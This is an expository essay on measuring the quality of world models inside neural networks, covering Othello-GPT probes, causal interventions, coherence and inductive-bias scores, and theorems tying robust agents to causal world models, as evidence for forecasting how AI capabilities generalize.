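# World-model quality as evidence for forecasting how AI capabilities generalize

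## World models inside neural networks and three questions a forecaster asks

In machine learning, a world model is an internal representation of the states of some domain and how those states change. The domain can be as small as a game board or as large as a robot's surroundings. Engineers sometimes build world models into systems deliberately, but researchers have also found them in neural networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate from test scores, which measure performance only in the situations the tests contain. If researchers could also measure world-model quality, meaning how well the internal representation matches the domain, they might be able to tell how a network will cope with unfamiliar situations, when it will gain new abilities, and how much ability it already has but does not show. These measurements are also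 relevant to a claim from AI safety research that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning a system's pursuit of the goals its developers intend.

### Networks that predict the next token

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It works in layers, each of which transforms the numbers that the previous layer produced. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations vary with the input.

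A language model is a neural network that works on text, which its developers cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Its basic task is to assign a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the probability of a whole sequence as a chain of such predictions:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

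To train the network, developers run it on real sequences, check how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. They repeat this a huge number of times over a large body of text, a phase called pretraining. Afterwards they usually train the network further, on smaller and more carefully chosen data (fine-tuning) and by rewarding good outputs (reinforcement learning). Along the way they save copies of the network, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working network, so a researcher can compare them to look for when an ability or an internal structure first appears.

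Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution, and inputs that differ from it systematically are out-of-distribution. A new input can still be in-distribution. For a network trained on ordinary chess games, a game that nobody has ever played is in-distribution if ordinary players produce it by playing as usual. A position that no legal sequence of moves could reach is out-of-distribution.

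### Othello-GPT

The board game Othello made this subject concrete. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's color, and every trapped disc changes color. One move can therefore change squares some distance away, and telling whether the next move is legal requires knowing what is on the board.

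In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, only on lists of moves from Othello games. The network, which they named Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are filled when the game starts). It received no board, no rules and no hint that square C4 is next to B4.

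After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases on games outside the training set, compared with 93.29% before training. A copy trained on human championship games (about 140,000, with a fifth held back for testing) made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorized them all, but Li and colleagues tested for memorization anyway. They trained a new copy on 20 million games from which they had removed every game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate was 0.02%, which recall of move sequences cannot explain. The positions may still have been familiar, since different orders of play can lead to the same board.

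A large collection of rules of thumb might produce legal play, so the researchers also looked inside the network. They used a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. They ran the trained network on many partial games, recorded the activations at one layer, and paired each record with the true content of a square (black, white or empty). They trained the classifier on some of these pairs and tested it on others. The network's input contains only move names, not the contents of the squares.

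The simplest probes are linear, computing weighted sums of the activations. They did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer. Their error on a network with random, untrained weights was only somewhat higher, at 26.7%, because even a random network preserves some trace of the moves. A slightly more powerful probe, a tiny two-layer neural network, had 1.7% error on the trained network and 25.4% on the random one. This gap shows that training, rather than the power of the probe, made the board recoverable.

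Even so, a probe establishes only decodability, meaning how accurately an outside observer can recover the fact from the activations. The later layers might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations partway through a game. For a square holding a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the edit at every layer from the fourth onward, because later layers otherwise drew on unedited information and undid the change. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. Over 1,000 positions reachable in real play, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position. It would have averaged 2.68 if it had kept predicting moves for the original board.

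Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can produce. The average error was 0.06, against a baseline of 2.59. The predictions followed the edited board even though these boards are out-of-distribution by construction. This is evidence that the model uses its internal representation causally, since changing how a fact is represented changes the output in the way the fact implies.

The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to identify each disc's color. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with different labels. They labeled each square by whether it held a disc of the player about to move ("mine"), a disc of the opponent ("yours") or nothing. With those labels a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. The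 player to move changes every turn, so the pattern that marks "mine" stands for black on one move and white on the next, and a single weighted sum cannot give the color. Editing also became easier. Adding a fixed vector to the activations at each layer flipped a disc with 0.10 errors on average and removed one with 0.02.

That correction shows that a probe can understate the quality of a network's world model. A researcher who had tried only the linear black-and-white probe would have concluded that the network represented the board poorly, when in fact the probe tested for the wrong encoding. Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, which suggests that it also uses shortcuts. Later, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*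 (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models and reported accuracies of up to 99% in recovering the board layout.

### Found models and built ones

Three of the Othello-GPT researchers, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), later tried to clarify what the finding means in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They compare two ways of getting a simplified description of the world, such as the position of every disc. The first derives the description directly from the world. The second goes from the world to the network's input, then to its activations, and then to a description through some simple function, such as a linear map. If both give the same description, they say the activations contain a world model.

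This condition alone would be too easy to satisfy, so they add others. If an equally simple function could compute the description directly from the input, the network did not learn it. If an equally simple function could compute it from the output, the training task required the network to represent it. For example, a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative will unsurprisingly represent sentiment. They call a world model emergent if it can't be computed this simply from the output, and they distinguish this from the more common use of "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly.

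Their definition covers only states, but a full world model also includes how actions change those states. The Othello evidence for such changes is thinner, though Nanda and colleagues did find that a linear probe can also detect which discs the latest move flipped.

Some people also use the term for models that engineers build deliberately. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which simulate the future step by step, from implicit ones, in which knowledge of the world sits in learned representations without a separate simulator. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, has an explicit world model. One component predicts the next internal state from the current one and a candidate action, and the system uses it to search through many simulated futures before it moves. Engineers designed that component, so they know where it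 is. Othello-GPT has an implicit world model, and researchers needed probes to find its representation of the board.

Papers use these labels differently. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) reserves "explicit" for hand-written simulators and counts any learned model as implicit, so MuZero would be implicit rather than explicit. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, a network may not contain a world model even if its makers call it one.

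Implicit world models are the kind that matters for forecasting the abilities of language models, because training starts with next-token prediction, which includes no simulator. Language models show signs of having them too. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) could read the relative positions of objects in a short description from the activations of Meta's language model LLaMA-3.2. But a general-purpose model is not trained on one tidy game, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that the most anyone will find in one is a set of local world models, each valid in some contexts and irrelevant in others. Zhu adds that a network can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting the results of an unfamiliar action.

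### Three forecasting questions

A program could play perfect tic-tac-toe from a stored table of the right reply to every sequence of moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use a similar example to explain why they do not take accuracy as proof of a world model. The table and a program that tracks the board would score the same on the tested inputs. If the board gained a row, the table would be useless, while the program that tracks the board might need only a small change. This difference matters to anyone forecasting what AI systems will do. It affects at least three questions, each of which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the predictions that a better understanding of network internals might make possible.

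One question a forecaster asks is how well an existing system's competence will carry over to unfamiliar situations, for which there are no test results. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a finite set of tests cannot fully capture a model's behavior, since some of it may appear only in circumstances nobody foresaw.

A forecaster may ask when an ability will appear in a system that is still in training or does not exist yet. The answer is a date or an amount of training. The forecaster wants a leading indicator, which is a measurement that changes before the ability appears and does not change when the ability is not coming. A measurement that rises in every training run can't distinguish runs that will produce the ability from runs that won't.

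One question is how much ability a model has but does not express. Othello-GPT's vocabulary consists entirely of squares, so it cannot state the color of the disc on C4, yet a probe reads that color from its activations almost without error. This is an example of latent knowledge, which is information that a researcher can read from a model's internals but that does not show in its answers. Capability overhang is the ability that a trained system already has and that better prompting, tools or light further training would bring out. Methods for bringing it out are called elicitation. A model can have latent knowledge without capability overhang, because a fact may be readable in the activations even if no prompt or light training would turn it into useful behavior. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can hide an ability that simple changes to the model then restore, so a poor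 test result may be weak evidence of what the system can do.

### The argument in five steps

The hope that world-model quality can help with these questions rests on a chain of claims:

1. Researchers can measure the quality of a network's world model.
2. The measured quality predicts how competently the network performs out-of-distribution.
3. During training, the measured quality improves before the corresponding behavior does.
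4. The measurement adds something to what trends in behavior, such as rising benchmark scores, already tell a forecaster.
5. Developers can take the measurement on the largest training runs, and early enough to act on it.

The claims are logically separate, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Even if finished networks with better world models handle strange inputs better, the world model may not form early. It might improve in step with behavior, in which case it would help to judge a finished system but give no warning about one still in training. And even if the world model did form early in every training run examined, a forecaster who extended the curve of test scores might have predicted the same date for the capability's arrival.

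Different forecasters also need different parts of the chain. Someone deciding whether to deploy a finished system in a new setting needs a measure that predicts out-of-distribution competence better than ordinary test results do, but the measure does not have to change before the capability appears. Someone looking for unexpressed ability needs a measure and a reason to think that elicitation could bring out what a probe can read. Only someone who wants early warning on a frontier training run, one that produces a model at the leading edge of capability, needs all five parts.

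Othello-GPT shows what the claim about large training runs requires in practice. Nanda and colleagues could train their probes on 3.5 million game sequences with a correct label for every square because the true board was known after every move. To do the same for a model trained on much of the internet, someone would have to decide which domains to check, what states each domain has and how to label them, all while the training run is still under way.

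## Four ways to measure the quality of a world model

Researchers tested Othello-GPT's world model for decodability and causal use. Both properties now have standard scores, and later work has added scores for coherence and inductive bias. A network is coherent if it treats histories that lead to the same state alike and histories that lead to different states differently. Its inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to learn when someone adapts it to a small new dataset. The same network can score well on one measure and poorly on another, so a forecaster who relies on one needs to know what it leaves out.

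The definitions are easier to follow in a world much smaller than Othello. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trains networks on the moves of a walker on a line with up to five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token moves it left or right or leaves it in place. With five positions, it cannot go left from position 1 or right from position 5. The state is the walker's position, but the network receives only the moves. Many sequences of moves lead to the same state. For example, "right, left" and "stay, stay" both end at position 1.

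### Decodability

Suppose a researcher trains a probe g to read the state z from the activations h at one layer, then tests it on N histories that she kept out of the probe's training. Decodability is the share it gets right:

accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[g(hᵢ) = zᵢ]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

A high score can come from the probe rather than the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, a network with random weights might keep a trace of every move the walker made. A large probe could then count the moves itself and recover the position almost perfectly, even though the network had never computed it.

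Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this, which they call a control task. They worked with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model. The real task has 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared, regardless of the sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can do well only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

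selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could learn almost any labeling of the words, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. When its hidden layer was reduced to ten units, it still scored 97.2% on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

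Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe exploits it. Comparing checkpoints by probe accuracy could mislead in the same way, since accuracy might rise only because the inputs became easier to identify.

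*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memorizer, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on a control task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's representations contain nothing useful for learning random labels. As an alternative to control tasks, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorizes the labels then needs extra bits.

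A control works best when it targets the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how early a state comes. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. In Othello, the equivalent shortcut is the move number, because later boards hold more discs.

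A probe for facts about the real world may succeed because of word associations in text. For example, it might recover a city's latitude because the city's name tends to appear near words like "snow". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that neither high accuracy nor success on places left out of the probe's training can distinguish a representation of the world from such associations. It proposes a baseline that takes little compute and needs no access to the model. The paper concludes only that decoding results alone are compatible with either a world model or word associations. It does not conclude that language models lack world models, because they beat the baseline.

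### Causal use

Even a perfectly selective probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. The Othello researchers tested this by adjusting activations until a probe's reading changed, but doing so can produce activations unlike any the network generates itself. Researchers now more commonly copy activations from another run of the same network.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, illustrate this with the question of whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A program could answer it by making two comparisons and combining them:

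answer = [price > lower bound] and [price < upper bound]

This program is the high-level model, a hypothesis about how the network works. To test it, the researcher takes two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base has bounds 3 and 8 and a price of 10. The price meets the lower bound but not the upper, so the answer is no. The source has bounds 6 and 9 and a price of 4, which meets the upper bound but not the lower, so the answer is also no. The researcher runs the network on the base but replaces its internal result for the upper-bound comparison with the one from the source. If the hypothesis is right, both comparisons should now succeed and the answer should change to yes, which copying either input's answer could not produce.

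In a real network the result of a comparison is usually spread over many activations. Let r be the vector of activations at one place in the network, and let Q be a matrix that picks out the few directions in which the result is supposed to lie. The swap is:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) · r_base + QᵀQ · r_source

The first term keeps everything in the base outside those directions, and the second inserts the source's value along them. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the high-level model behave alike:

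IIA = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[network's output after swap i = high-level model's output after swap i]

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. A network can therefore have perfect accuracy and still have low IIA. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example, but it shows low IIA only for one assumed location of the values inside the network, and they might be stored elsewhere. Researchers therefore usually train Q on pairs of inputs to make IIA as high as possible.

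This search has the same weakness as a powerful probe. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map from activations to high-level values can be any invertible function, rather than a linear one, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, such maps reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights, on a task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem, but only by assuming that networks store information linearly. The map needed for perfect IIA did become simpler as training progressed, so its complexity may carry information about the network.

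High IIA also does not mean that a representation predicts whether the network will answer correctly. Huang and colleagues found some high-IIA representations in early layers that predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

### Coherence

Coherence can be measured from a model's outputs alone. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, start with worlds that can be written as a deterministic finite automaton, which has finite lists of states and tokens and a rule that gives the next state for every state and token. Illegal moves lead to a reject state with no way out. The walker can be described with five ordinary states and three tokens.

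The obvious test is whether the model's next token is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which allows exactly the legal tokens after every history also generates exactly the legal sequences, and so has recovered the automaton. But a model that is almost perfect on this test can still be far from recovering it. Their example is a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

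A model that always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, yet on a board with 1,000 rows it passes the next-move test in over 99% of states. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, which makes 1,001⁷ states. No column is full in 1,000⁷ of them, or 99.3%, so every move in those states is legal.

The test fails because single moves rarely separate two states. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem from formal language theory, for any two states of a minimal automaton (one with no redundant states), some sequence of tokens is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence can be long. Suppose two boards are identical except that column 3 has five discs on one and eight on the other. Both have room for 992 more discs in column 3, but the 993rd fits only on the first board.

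Vafa and colleagues call the sequences that are legal from both states the interior. The boundary between state q₁ and state q₂ contains the sequences that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ at the last token. The run of 993 discs is one of these. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest boundary sequence has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards.

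The scores compare the true boundary with the one implied by the model. Let W(q) be the set of sequences that are legal from state q, and let M(s) be the set of sequences the model accepts after history s, meaning that it gives every token in them a probability above some threshold ε. The model's own boundary, B_M(s₁, s₂), contains the sequences it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂, where every shorter opening is accepted after both. B_W(q₁, q₂) is the true boundary, and s₁ and s₂ are histories that lead to q₁ and q₂. Then:

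boundary recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|

boundary precision = |B_M(s₁, s₂) ∩ (W(q₁) \ W(q₂))| / |B_M(s₁, s₂)|

The bars give the number of members in a set, and M(s₁) \ M(s₂) means the members of M(s₁) that are not in M(s₂). Recall is the share of real differences between the states that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences the model draws between them that are real.

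Vafa and colleagues average these over many pairs of histories. When the two histories lead to different states, they report distinction recall and distinction precision. When the histories lead to the same state, the true boundary is empty, so they report only compression precision, which is 1 if the model accepts the same sequences after both histories and 0 otherwise.

The uniform model accepts every sequence after every history, so it never distinguishes one history from another. Its compression precision is a perfect 1 because it treats histories that lead to the same board alike, but its boundary recall is 0 for every pair of different boards. A high compression score is therefore weak evidence of a good world model unless the model also distinguishes different states.

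There are too many possible sequences to check them all, so Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations per pair of histories. One mismatch is enough to fail the compression test, and sampling can miss mismatches, so the reported compression precision is an upper bound. The scores also depend heavily on the threshold ε. For a model they trained on random routes through Manhattan, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.000001 raised compression precision from 0.16 to 0.99 and cut distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11. The threshold can also penalize skill. A model trained on expert games may give a legal but terrible move almost no probability, and if that probability falls below ε, the move counts as illegal under the model.

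### Inductive bias

Coherence describes how a finished model behaves on the task it learned, but much of a language model's value comes from adapting it to new tasks with a small amount of data. A small dataset never determines the answers to all other inputs, so any learning method has to favor some ways of extrapolating over others. If a network has learned the walker's position, then after a little training on a new task that depends on position, it should extrapolate based on position.

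Vafa and colleagues turned this into a test in 2025. The researcher postulates a world model, which is a rule φ that assigns a state to each history. A dataset is consistent with the world model if every label depends only on the state. To build such a dataset for the walker, the researcher labels each position 0 or 1 by coin flip, samples some histories, and gives each the label of its final position. She then fine-tunes a copy of the network on them. Vafa and colleagues repeat this with 100 datasets of 100 examples each, always starting from the same network, and collect the predictions of all 100 copies on the same held-out histories.

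They do not score the accuracy of these predictions, because a dataset may leave the label of some state open. They look instead at pairs of histories, x and x′. Writing m_D(x) for the prediction on x after training on dataset D, the two scores are:

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

The probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs. R-IB measures how often the network gives the same prediction to histories that end in the same state. D-IB measures how often it gives different predictions to histories that end in different states. A network that always predicts 1 has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0. Since the labels are coin flips, two different states share a label half the time, so even an ideal learner would have a raw D-IB of about 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore report both scores rescaled so that 1 is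 perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

Where the states are continuous, as with the positions and velocities of planets, two histories almost never share a state exactly. The general version of the test therefore measures how well the predictions for one input can be computed from the predictions for another across all the datasets:

predictability(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ loss( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) ) ]

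Here h ranges over a chosen set of simple functions. Vafa and colleagues compute the same quantity for an oracle, a learner that receives the true state directly. If the network has the right inductive bias, its values match the oracle's.

This approach depends only on whether two histories share a state, so unlike a probe, it is unaffected by whether the network encodes Othello discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". When a probe could read several groupings of histories from the same activations, this approach also shows which grouping the network uses when it learns.

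The test has to rule out shortcuts. If a researcher samples Othello games at random, two games almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A network that only detected reordered moves would then appear to track the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders. The score depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the network, so a poor result could reflect a badly chosen learning rate. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues ran networks with random starting weights through the same procedure.

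### Networks that pass one measure and fail another

Three invented networks for the five-position walker show how the measures can give different results. The idle tracker computes the position in its middle layers, but its final layers don't use it and give each of the three moves a probability of one third. The end detector also computes the position, but its final layers keep only whether the walker is at the left end, the right end or in between, which is all it needs to predict the legal moves. The short counter tracks the position correctly for fifty moves, then guesses from the last few moves.

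| Network | Linear probe for position | Swapping the position | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Likely inductive bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle tracker | Near 100% | Output never changes | 1 | 0 | Good, if fine-tuning connects the position to the output |
| End detector | Near 100% in the middle layers | Output changes correctly | 1 | 1 | Low D-IB, because it merges positions 2, 3 and 4 |
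| Short counter | Near 100% on short histories | Correct on short histories | Below 1 on long histories | Below 1 on long histories | Low R-IB when histories vary in length |

The idle tracker has a readable world model that has no effect on its output, but its IIA would not be zero. Every move is legal from positions 2, 3 and 4, so if the swapped-in positions are evenly spread, the tracker's unchanged output is correct for 60% of swaps. An IIA result therefore needs a baseline, such as the score of the same network without the swap.

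The end detector performs its training task perfectly but lacks a useful basis for new tasks. Vafa and colleagues suspected that real networks have this problem. To check, they split D-IB into one score for pairs of states with the same legal moves and another for pairs with different legal moves. If the first score is lower than the second, that suggests the network groups states by their legal moves.

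The short counter's weakness shows only in tests that include long histories, whichever formula is used. Because each measure misses something, some studies combine them. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), for example, uses both linear probes and the probabilities that language models give to valid and invalid actions.

### The need for a known world

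All four measures require someone to know the true world in advance. A probe needs the correct state for every history, and a swap needs a rule for what the output should become. The coherence scores require knowing which sequences are legal and which histories lead to the same state, and the inductive bias scores need the rule φ. A short program supplies all of this for Othello, but nobody has such a program for a company, a legal system or a living cell.

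Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their 2024 work is that it covers only finite automata, though they suspect that the ideas of compression and distinction carry over to richer settings. Their 2025 method works with any world model that a researcher can write down. A poor score shows only that the network does not match that model, and the network might match a different description of the same domain.

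Software is probably the most promising open domain, because a running program has an exact state. A researcher could execute code, record the value of each variable after every line, and train probes to read those values from a model processing the same code. A compression test is also possible, because programmers can often make the same edits in different orders and end up with identical files, and a coherent model should treat the resulting projects alike. But these tests cover only the code. The domain also includes whether the program does what its users want, which no interpreter can compute.

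Where no exact state is available, the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes indirect measures. For software, it suggests the success rate on multi-file repairs in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, because such repairs require a model to keep track of the codebase across many dependent edits. For science, it suggests checking whether a model puts laboratory actions in a valid causal order, such as heating a substance before measuring its temperature. These checks are easy to run, but they test behavior. A model can fail a large repair for many reasons besides a poor world model, and a valid order of actions is similar to a legal next move, which the uniform Connect-4 model almost always produces. A forecaster who already follows benchmark scores would learn little from these checks.

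In chemistry and biology, a better option may be to test whether a model makes the same predictions from two descriptions that experts know refer to the same thing. This is a compression test without an automaton, so experts don't need to list all the possible states. Vafa and colleagues cite a study in which language models made inconsistent predictions for different representations of the same molecule. The test needs to be paired with a distinction test, since a model that gives every molecule the same prediction would pass. It also works only where experts know the descriptions are equivalent. They know this for molecular notations but rarely for cells, because two cells that have been through different experiments may look the same and still respond differently to the next one.

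## Theorems that tie broad competence to a world model

Measuring the quality of a system's world model helps a forecaster only if a poor model limits what the system can do. Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems showing that, under certain assumptions, an agent (a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome) must have learned a model of its environment if it performs well across a wide enough range of situations or goals. In 1991, by contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses.

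The theorems measure performance by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible strategy. If the best strategy averages 10 points and the agent averages 9, its regret is 1. Unpredictability alone does not create regret. Someone who guesses fair coin flips correctly half the time has zero regret, because no strategy does better on average.

### Adapting to a changed environment

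Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied what an agent must know to keep performing well when its environment changes. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The network captures correlations and can also be used to predict what happens when someone steps in and changes a variable. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its score depends on the decision and the variables.

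The theorem covers changes that either set a variable to a fixed value or transform it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as moving every object in an image ten pixels to the left, as well as random mixtures of these changes. It assumes that the agent has low regret under all of them, including changes to variables it cannot observe, though the agent may know which change has occurred. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine the score, which is true of labeling an image but not of driving a car. Finally, it assumes that the best strategy depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could succeed without knowing anything about the environment.

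If the agent has zero regret, its decisions under all these changes determine the whole network upstream of the score, both the arrows and the probabilities. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments that would almost never arise by chance. If the regret is at most δ, the recovered probabilities P′ satisfy:

|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

γ(0) = 0, and γ grows in proportion to δ while δ is small compared with the best achievable score. The recovered network may lack weak causal links.

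The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose a doctor earns one point for treating an infected patient or leaving an uninfected one alone, and nothing otherwise. She sees no symptoms, but she knows that 80% of unvaccinated patients are infected. An observer who knows only the scoring rule wants to find this number. He sends her a group in which a share q are unvaccinated and he has cured the rest, and he tells her q but not which patients are which. The infected share is 0.8q, so she should treat everyone while this is above one half. As he lowers q, she stops treating at q = 0.625, and he computes 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. If he repeats this with patients he has vaccinated and gets a different rate, he learns that vaccination affects infection.

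*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes one of the main restrictions by proving a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves through a factory.

The theorem also implies a limit on training. Observations alone often cannot show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't settle this, no training method can guarantee an agent that adapts to all the changes. A forecaster can apply this limit without looking inside a network, by asking whether the available data could reveal the causal structure.

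### Pursuing long goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s never changes. The agent sees the state fully, has at least two actions to choose from, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A world model here means an approximation of P(s′ | s, a).

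A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or in the next step, and its depth is the number of subgoals. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Regret is now relative, so an agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 48% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with error:

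|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent that fails often can have the same error guarantee as an optimal one if it handles deeper goals. When P is 0.5, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.05 if an optimal agent handles goals of depth 201, or if an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate handles goals of depth 2,001. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and an optimal agent handles depth 201, the permitted error is about 0.003, three times P, so even a broadly competent agent may know little about rare accidents.

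Agents that pursue only one-step goals need no world model. If every action in some state had the same effects, any choice would be optimal for such goals, so an observer could not infer the probabilities of those effects from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even a rough estimate of these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for one-step goals.

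### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose a warehouse robot's grip on a box holds with probability 0.7. The robot acts as if it knows this probability, but an observer doesn't know it. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press button A and then grip the box successfully at most k times in ten tries, or press button B and then succeed more than k times. The robot must return to the box after each try. The observer can tell from the first button press which alternative the robot is pursuing, without watching any grips.

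| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

An optimal robot switches from B to A at k = 7. The algorithm published by Richens and colleagues raises k from 1 until the agent first chooses "at most k", calls that value k*, and returns (k* − ½)/n, where n is now the number of tries. With ten tries, this gives 0.65. The proof of the general error bound uses k*/n instead, which gives 0.70. Each try adds two subgoals (returning to grip the box, then the result) and the first button press adds one, so a goal with ten tries has depth 21. With 100 tries, the switch comes at k = 70 and the algorithm returns 0.695.

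Regret makes the switching point less precise. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose A at k = 6, because A's 35% chance of success is more than half of B's 65%. It may also choose B at k = 7. The switch can come at 6, 7 or 8, so the algorithm may return 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. The observer recovers the entire transition function by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

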